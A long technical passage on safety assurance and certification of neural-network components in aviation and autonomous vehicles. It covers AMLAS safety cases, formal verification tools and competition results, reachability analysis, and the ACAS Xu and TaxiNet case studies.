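MLEAP studied generalisation and robustness as well as data. EASA drew on its early findings for the 2024 paper, which still offers test-set bounds as a stopgap. The paper calls mathematical proof of robustness promising but limited so far to "local evaluations", meaning checks around particular inputs. MLEAP's final report proposed a practical development pipeline for the W-shaped process. EASA's announcement of the report is otherwise modest, saying that the team identified and assessed "some methods and tools".

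### Turning the evidence into an argument

Developers need an argument, as well as test results, to explain why a system should be considered safe. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York for writing this argument. For each of six stages, AMLAS supplies an argument pattern, which is a template with blanks for the system's own claims, assumptions and evidence. The completed patterns form a safety case for the learned component. The argument for a network that detects road signs might run as follows, with evidence from EASA's process alongside.

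| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence from the W |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements fit the detector's role in this car on these roads | Hazard analysis, operational design domain |
| 2. Requirements | Detecting signs this accurately, at this distance, is enough to meet them | Reviewed requirements |
| 3. Data | The images cover the signs and conditions the car will meet | Labelling and completeness reports |
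| 4. Learning | The training method suits the requirements | Training records, validation results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirements on new images | Test-set and robustness results |
| 6. Deployment | It still does so inside the car | Tests on the target processor with real sensors |

Writing the argument out can expose gaps that a checklist hides. Paterson and colleagues stress that safety depends on context, so a detector that recognises 99% of signs may still be unsafe. Confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign is dangerous, and so is recognising a stop sign correctly but applying it to the wrong road, if the car then brakes hard on a motorway. An overall accuracy score doesn't reveal such cases, so developers have to address them in the stage 2 argument. That argument can still rest on a false assumption, and Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in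 the wrong setting can be dangerous.

### When a simulator replaces the dataset

AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to inspect. The controller learns by acting, usually in a simulator, and its actions determine which situations it encounters. If it learns early to avoid one part of the domain, it gets little practice there.

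*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. It applies the usual criteria for data to the simulator, which must be relevant, giving the controller the kind of inputs the real sensors will give; accurate, behaving as the real world does; and complete, covering the operating environment. Training must be balanced, so that the controller explores widely and returns to situations where it needs more practice.

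Three plans replace the datasets. The training plan covers the setup, including the choice of simulator and how practice runs begin and end. The internal test plan describes the developers' own checks. An independent team writes the verification plan to find out when the controller fails. Developers do not see this plan while they work, so it serves as a hidden test set.

The team's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and keep the probability of hitting an obstacle at or below 0.1. These requirements apply to whole journeys because a single action, such as turning left, is rarely safe or unsafe by itself.

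Hoeffding's inequality also applies here. For 1,000 independent simulated missions, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the vehicle must succeed in about 64% of them to support a claim of 60%. Even then, the claim holds only for the simulator. The 20-step limit is harder to support because it is not stated as a probability, and no number of trial runs can show that the vehicle will never exceed it.

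The reward needs as much scrutiny as the simulator. Suppose engineers award 100 points for reaching the goal and deduct one for each step in an unsafe zone. If a route with 30 unsafe steps raises the chance of arrival from 50% to 90%, it gains an average of 40 points and loses 30. The controller will learn to take that route and break the 20-step limit. Before training, engineers using AMLAS-RL therefore identify the safety rules that compete with the goal. They can then score violations separately from the reward and cap that score, although this method normally limits the *average*, so individual missions may still exceed the cap. Imrie and colleagues also treat the reward as weak evidence, because a rising score shows that the controller is learning but reveals little about how it behaves.

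Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose further requirements for aviation. The simulated aircraft must resemble the real one, and no sequence of actions may lead to an undesirable state, even if each action is permissible by itself. They also point out that retraining can change how the network uses all its inputs, so in safety-critical uses a retrained network is a new model that must be certified again.

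EASA's 2024 paper left out reinforcement learning, but the proposed Issue 3, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds it. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft requires developers to show that the training data, scenarios or knowledge base, depending on the kind of AI, are correct, complete and representative. For reinforcement learning, the simulator's scenarios are the natural counterpart of the image collection. Developers must still provide evidence that the model can handle situations that were not in its training. The draft also covers systems that act with little or no human involvement, where nobody may be available to correct a controller that learned from an unrealistic simulator.

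### Can a good process produce an unsafe model?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE puts more emphasis on how developers work than on what they deploy. A team could follow every step and still produce a bad network. The FAA has instead described six characteristics of a trained model, and it expects applicants to set requirements for them and show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

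| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Computed against labelled distance from the centre line |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What it reports when the camera sees a taxiway |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Average error on new landings |
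| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the error is under half a metre |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | Shift in computed distance when the image darkens slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Whether they include night and rain |

Some of the measurements are immature. Durand and colleagues noted in 2023 that an FAA indicator of how well training data cover the operating range was limited to a single neuron.

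Durand and colleagues take the objection further and would treat the network as a black box, as engineers treat hardware, judging it by its performance across the declared domain. A separate quality or certification team would keep a test set that the developers never see. For certification, developers would have to ensure that at least that test set and everything needed to rebuild the finished model are traceable. Records of how they trained it would matter much less.

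Records of the data and training cannot make a network safe, but how much confidence a test of the network deserves depends on how it was developed. Two networks with identical weights on identical hardware behave identically, however carefully their makers worked, and an engineer can test that behaviour without knowing anything about the training. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, therefore goes too far in stating that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

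The 1.2% bound holds only if the test images are independent, typical of those seen in service, correctly labelled and unknown to the developers. Nobody can establish all of that from the images alone, so the certifier needs records of who collected, labelled and stored them. Durand and colleagues likewise want developers to track every change to the data. EASA relies on tests as well as records, and much of its W-shaped process consists of testing the trained model and then the converted one.

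Testing and good records together still don't guarantee correct behaviour. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. This limits the sealed-box approach as much as EASA's. EASA is cautious for the same reason. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially accept only applications whose learned components are below assurance levels A and B. That would exclude the runway system, because its failures could be catastrophic.

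## What can be proved about a trained network?

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs that were never tested. An engineer supplies a network f, a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that f(x) lies in S for every x in X. For the runway network, X might be every image that differs from one photograph by at most 1% of full brightness at each pixel, and S might be every distance within half a metre of the true one.

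The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside S) or run out of time. A *sound* verifier never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. A *complete* verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time.

### Why exact proof is hard

The on/off neurons described earlier are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. When z is negative, the unit is off and outputs 0, and when z is positive, it is on and outputs z.

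If an engineer knew which ReLUs were on, the network would reduce to one linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly. But different inputs switch on different ReLUs, and each on/off pattern has its own formula. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

Many activation patterns never occur, so a clever verifier can skip most of them, though probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete, by showing that ReLUs can compute logical operations. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, one ReLU can compute "a or b or c" as 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on a huge class of logic problems, and most computer scientists believe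 that no such method exists.

### Four methods on one small network

Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2.

As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1. When x is above 1, both ReLUs are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1. Suppose the property to prove is that y is never negative.

*Constraint solving* searches for a counterexample. The solver writes the network as equations, adds the condition y < 0 and looks for a solution. The first ReLU never switches off, because x is never negative. If the second is off, y = x, which is not negative, and if it is on, y = 1. Both cases contradict y < 0, so the property holds. This method is exact, but every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, postpones the doubling. It allows trial values that temporarily violate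 a ReLU's equation, repairs them, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after five repairs.

*Interval bounds* are much faster. The verifier replaces each number with a range and passes the ranges through the network. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. Subtracting gives a range for y of −1 to 2, which is correct but too wide to prove the property. y could reach −1 only if x were 0 in the first ReLU and 2 in the second. The range includes −1 because the verifier bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same x.

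Suppose we split the input range at x = 1. On the lower half, the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 1 and the second always outputs 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. On the upper half, the first outputs between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This proves the property, because y is never negative on either half, although the upper limit of 2 is still twice the true maximum.

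*Linear bounds* track x with lines instead of fixed numbers. On the upper half, the ReLUs equal x and x − 1, so the verifier subtracts them and gets y = 1 exactly.

Linear bounds can also work without a split. Over the full range, the second ReLU is never more than x/2 and never less than α(x − 1), for any α from 0 to 1. It follows that y is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − α(x − 1), whose largest value is 2 − α. Setting α to 0 gives an upper bound of 2, and setting it to 1 gives the true maximum of 1. Modern verifiers automatically search for lines that give tight bounds.

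In deep networks, even the best lines leave some slack, which grows from layer to layer. To deal with this, a verifier can use *branch and bound*: it computes bounds, splits the problem if they are too loose, and repeats both steps for each part, discarding parts as it proves them. It can split an input range, as at x = 1, or treat a ReLU's on and off states as separate cases. Splitting input ranges suits a network with five inputs but is usually hopeless for one with thousands of pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

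### ACAS Xu: 45 networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3.

Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table computed in advance by planning. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

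The system uses seven pieces of information: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Engineers chose nine values for the time, paired each with the five possible previous advisories, and made a separate network for each of the 45 pairs. Each network takes the other five measurements, passes them through six layers containing 300 ReLUs in total, and gives every advisory a score. The system then selects the advisory with the lowest score.

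Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give wrong outputs between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties and used Reluplex to check them. Property 3, for example, covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards the drone. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score for any of these inputs.

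| Property | Networks | Result | Solving time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
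| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

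The completed checks took about ten days of computing time. For property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million case splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

The two false properties failed for different reasons. Property 2 failed because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers reported that this behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. Property 8 failed because Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

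The proofs also cover less than they may seem to. In property 3, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet, so they are less than a second apart. Proving that the network will not report "clear" at that point is useful, but a safe system would have turned the drone much earlier. Whether the drone turns in time depends on the whole series of advisories and on how it flies, which the next section covers.

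Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network that the organisers set, with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The set included property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours, and property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle.

### How far verifiers have come

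Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools attempted up to 24 regular benchmarks containing 3,373 problems, on networks with between a few hundred and 138 million weights. The table gives results for the four highest-scoring tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

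| Tool | Problems solved | Share | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple's result may be a better guide to what an ordinary engineering team could achieve, because its developer built it partly to show how much non-experts can verify.

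The winner's 94% is somewhat inflated by two small text classifiers, which account for nearly a third of the problems. α,β-CROWN solved all of those, and without them its share falls to 91%. The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems on the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 123 of 200 on two image networks with about 70,000 weights each. These two were transformers, which contain operations more complicated than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easiest problems.

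A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a faulty tool that reported a proof every time could also get a perfect score. Because ACT had ten wrong answers or missing counterexamples on other benchmarks, its perfect score on this one is weak evidence.

Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check, and a false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample because it could put an unsafe network into service. The competition winner's one error came on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches would miss them. Developers can reduce the risk by using two independently written verifiers, or one that produces a proof for a separate program to check. The organisers hope to require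 such proofs eventually.

### Rounding can break a proof

Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but processors round the result of each operation, and the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network may add its numbers in different orders.

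In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding error to make verified networks mislabel images. They started with test images for which a complete verifier had proved that no small change to the pixels could alter the label. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, then found the nearby image that came closest to getting a different label. Finally, they changed that image's pixels by random amounts, at most 0.0000002 of full brightness at a time, until rounding error changed the label.

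Researchers tested proofs that a network would give the same label to every image close to a given one. They used 32 images from each of two datasets and five programs for running the networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network labelled differently despite the proof. These cases were artificial because they relied on carefully dimmed images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations around unaltered test images.

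Looser methods are less vulnerable to rounding errors because their slack can absorb them. CROWN, a verifier based on linear bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images in one dataset but for none of the dimmed versions. However, slack does not guarantee protection, and Jia and Rinard also fooled CROWN with a network built for the purpose.

For a numerical output such as distance from the centre line, a developer could prove a limit slightly stricter than the one needed. The margin must exceed the rounding error of both the verifier and the onboard program, so the developer must work out how large those errors can be. Alternatively, the developer could run the network in suitably designed whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order. Either way, the proof should cover the converted network.

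Ladner and colleagues faced the same problem when scoring the competition. They accept a counterexample whose output misses the required condition by up to 0.0001, but do not use such a counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both receive full points.

### "Detects every pedestrian" has no formula

The lack of a written specification is a harder problem than rounding, which has known remedies. ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. To prove that a camera network detects every pedestrian, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, which is no easier than defining a centre line in pixels.

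Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel had this problem in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* with a network that finds airport signs. They required it to work in "normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility" and to have an average precision above 95%. A verifier can't use either requirement. The first does not define a set of pixel values, and the second concerns an average over a dataset, so the network can meet it and still miss some signs. The team treated the training images as the rest of the network's requirements and had people review them. That may be adequate for their intended system, a level D aid that reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them. It would be much less convincing for an aircraft that taxis by itself.

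Researchers have two main ways around the problem. One is to start from a labelled image and require the network's answer to stay the same when the pixels change slightly. For example, a competition benchmark for object detection requires at least one of the network's boxes to still identify the same object after any small change to the image. This avoids having to define the object, but the proof covers only images close to the original.

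Engineers can also verify a camera-based controller by attaching a second network that generates its input images. In a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing by camera, the image network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so engineers can write properties in terms of position and heading. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in this benchmark, but each property required only that the controller stay close to a simpler approximation of itself. The proofs also cover only images that the image network can generate, so they don't apply to a wet taxiway if the network never learned to draw one.

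### What local robustness leaves out

Most proofs about image networks concern *local robustness*, meaning that every input within a distance ε of a chosen one gets the same answer. The largest distance for which this holds can vary widely between inputs. In one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample within 0.05 of one input, while the network was robust to changes of up to 0.1 around another.

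A proof of this kind applies to a new photograph only if every pixel is within ε of its value in the original. If ε is 1% of full brightness, the proof no longer applies when even one pixel differs by three grey levels out of 255. Two pictures of a runway taken a minute apart, with a cloud passing, would probably differ by more than that at many pixels. One competition benchmark builds its input sets from camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a moving vehicle.

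Robustness also does not guarantee correctness, because a network's answer can be both stable and wrong. A network that gave the same answer to every image would be perfectly robust. Engineers therefore often report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and whose labels a verifier proves stable. Training for robustness tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. One network in the 2026 competition, trained on small photographs to withstand changes of 2 grey levels, labelled 84% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66%. A network with the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, labelled 57% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35%.

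A certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test images supports a claim of about 65% on new images, because the Hoeffding margin is again 1.2 percentage points. This claim rests on the same assumptions as any other test result. The proofs add protection only against small disturbances to each image.

It is unclear how much credit a certifier should give for such proofs. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists formal methods among the relevant kinds of evidence but leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. A proof about a few thousand photographs seems to justify much less credit than a proof about every state a controller can meet.

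Proofs of the second kind are possible when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. One competition benchmark has 12 problems from control tasks with two to six state variables, and the verifier must check every state within set limits. Three tools solved all 12. The networks included the equations of motion, so the proofs also covered the state each action leads to. Most VNN-COMP problems leave out these equations. Sasaki (2026) notes that the competition focuses on open-loop properties, which concern a network's output for a given input and not how that output affects the next input.

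## Does the whole system stay safe when the network is steering?

In a closed loop, a proof about a single output, like the proofs for ACAS Xu, doesn't show where the vehicle will be a minute later.

TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, does the same job as the runway network described earlier. It uses camera images from a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, in metres, and its angle to that line, θ, in degrees. In the version studied in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), a hand-written rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

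If every estimate of θ is 2 degrees too high, the aircraft stops correcting when 0.74p = −0.88, which leaves it 1.2 metres to one side of the line. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was to stay within 1.5 metres, so this error alone causes most of the permitted deviation. The same error in a single image would hardly matter, because the aircraft would correct its course using the estimates from later images. Errors are dangerous when they persist or grow as the aircraft drifts away from the line.

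### Following every possible path

Reachability analysis encloses every state that the vehicle could get into:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Use a network verifier to bound the outputs for every state in the shape.
3. Push the shape through the equations of motion, allowing all of those outputs, and enclose the result in a new shape.
4. Repeat until the end of the period.

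If no shape touches an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for that period. If one does, the vehicle may actually be able to reach that state, or the enclosure may just be too loose.

Looseness in the bounds can build up very quickly. For example, a vehicle starts within 1 metre of the centre line. At each step, the controller moves it back by half its measured distance from the line, and the measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. After ten steps, the vehicle is always within about 0.1 metres of the line. A crude analysis bounds the correction separately, at up to 0.55 metres either way in the first step, and adds it to the range of positions. The resulting bound is 1.55 metres after one step and 63 metres after ten. This analysis ignores the link between position and correction, so it includes vehicles that are already too far right and steer further right.

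Engineers can limit this by splitting the starting states into small cells or by tracking how the output depends on the state. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) combined the network and the equations of motion into one function, then combined several steps into one larger network. On TaxiNet, the older cell-by-cell method produced a final reachable set 175% larger than theirs. But larger networks are harder to bound, which limits how many steps engineers can combine.

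### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that analyse whole control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The table shows a selection of these results.

| Task | State variables | Period | Result |
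|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead slows | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 3.2 seconds or less |
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height and stays there | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not |
| Double pendulum stays within limits | 4 | 1 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes; CORA could not |
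| Simplified aeroplane stays within limits | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it, but only for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it for all the starting states |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to analyze. The cart and pole have only four, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second analysis can lose precision at each of 500 steps. CORA succeeded after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. In the docking task, simulated spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time".

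These controllers have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and are far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. Progress has also slowed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reported better results than the year before, but in 2026 the tools proved and disproved essentially the same properties as in 2025. The main gain was speed, with JuliaReach running two to four times faster on several tasks.

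The training method can make a controller easier to verify. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

The results also depend on how the tool models the system. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement, while another, immrax, found a violation. The three modeled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, while immrax modeled it as updating continuously. A certifier would need to know which model matches the equipment.

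### Certificates that cover all future time

A certificate is a function used to prove something about every future step without tracing the vehicle's path. Let f(x) be the state one step after x, given the network's action.

A *Lyapunov function*, V, shows that a system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in a region around it. For every state x in the region except the target, V(f(x)) is less than V(x), so V decreases with each step. V is like height in a bowl, where a ball that always rolls downhill ends up at the bottom. The states with V below some limit c form a certified *region of attraction*, provided the conditions hold throughout it.

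A *barrier function*, B, shows that a system never becomes unsafe. It has three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(f(x)) ≤ 0 as well.

The vehicle then starts on the safe side of the barrier and no step can take it across.

For the vehicle that halves its distance from the line, suppose that anything beyond 3 metres is unsafe. B(x) = |x| − 1 works, because a vehicle within 1 metre of the line is within 0.55 metres after the next step, and so stays within 1 metre at every later step. If the measurements were perfect, V(x) = x² would be a Lyapunov function, since each step would cut it to a quarter. With measurement errors, V is certain to fall only when the vehicle is more than 0.1 metres away, so the proof shows that the vehicle gets close to the line but not that it reaches it.

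For complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network on sample states to serve as the certificate. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that breaks one of the certificate's conditions. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data, retrain and search again. They can train the controller at the same time. The loop may never finish, and failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification by training on sets of states, so that a training error of zero proves the certificate is valid.

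Much recent work tries to enlarge the certified region. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports significantly larger regions than earlier methods on every benchmark it used, and verifies them with an adapted version of α,β-CROWN. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive away from the target by design, so the verifier has less to check. It also extends the certified region after training, but leaves systems with more variables to future work.

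Many of the systems are still small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for a magnet that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic model with 1,000. This works because the systems are *monotone*, meaning that if one state starts at least as high as another in every variable, it stays at least as high. In such a traffic model, adding cars now never leads to fewer cars on any road later, so a check along the boundary of the safe region is enough. The taxiing aircraft isn't monotone, because moving it to the right makes it steer left, so this shortcut would not work for it.

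### ACAS Xu, traced back from the collision

Reluplex had proved that the early ACAS Xu networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether drones that follow the networks' advice avoid collisions.

The test conditions are as easy as possible for the system. Its sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory immediately, and both aircraft keep a constant speed, with the intruder flying straight. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Every encounter starts with them more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range.

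Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the collision states into 1,267,200 groups by relative position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing relative altitude. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the drone had followed a given advisory. Then they ran the networks and discarded the states where the networks would not have issued that advisory. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, that group of collisions could not happen. If the search reached states where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, there was a route from a legitimate start to a collision.

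To keep the number of network runs finite, the method *quantises* the states, rounding positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. The search then runs a network only once for each rounded state, so it works for a network of any design. Rounding can also create collisions that the original system would avoid, so the method replays each route to a collision without rounding. If the collision disappears, it makes the steps smaller and searches again.

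The first real collisions usually appeared within a minute. Four of them show how varied the failures were:

| Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone was already leaving the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back |
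| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft started at different altitudes, and the system kept the drone turning right until they met |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from weak left to strong right late in the encounter |

The second case is the most worrying, because without the system there would have been no collision. Developers had judged the networks partly by whether they reduced the total number of simulated collisions, and a system can reduce the total while causing a few new ones. In the fourth case, the advice switched just as the intruder's direction passed directly behind the drone. At that point the input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the direction has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

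Many of the collisions they found involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so they tried limiting the drone to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With this limit and smaller rounding steps, they proved the quantised system safe in 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. The system was unsafe again at drone speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, but only about one per 21 million when the altitudes differed at the start. In 150 million of those encounters, no drone that collided was flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search had found a collision at 964 feet per second.

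The collisions are stronger evidence because they happened under easy conditions, with perfect sensors and a pilot who obeyed instantly. The same conditions weaken the safety proof, which doesn't cover an intruder that turns or a pilot who reacts late. The proof also checks the separation only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Because the proof applies to the system with rounding, a developer relying on it would have to install the rounding too.

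The study shows that networks can pass sensible checks on individual outputs and still steer an aircraft into a collision. It examined a research prototype, so it does not show that any ACAS Xu system in service is unsafe.

### Putting the camera in the loop

ACAS Xu's inputs can be calculated from the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. TaxiNet's input is a photograph, and no equation gives the photograph a camera will take from a given position, so researchers have to use a substitute for the camera.

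Katz, Corso and colleagues attached an image-generating network, as described earlier. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers for other variation. They trained it on 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. They then divided the positions and angles into 16,384 cells and traced where the aircraft could go from each. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway at a reasonably small angle stays on the runway. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it is near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

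The guarantee again covers only images that the generator can produce, so the team calculated how closely the generator could match each training image. They also excluded extreme values of the two extra numbers, which often produced images with odd flaws. That was reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend partly on human judgement about which images are plausible.

*SAVER* (2024) got a less reassuring result with different images. It added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres off the line at an angle of 10 degrees. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft missed the target of being within 1 metre of the line with 90% likelihood. The two results are compatible because the generator was not built to produce that noise and the 1-metre target is stricter than staying on the runway.

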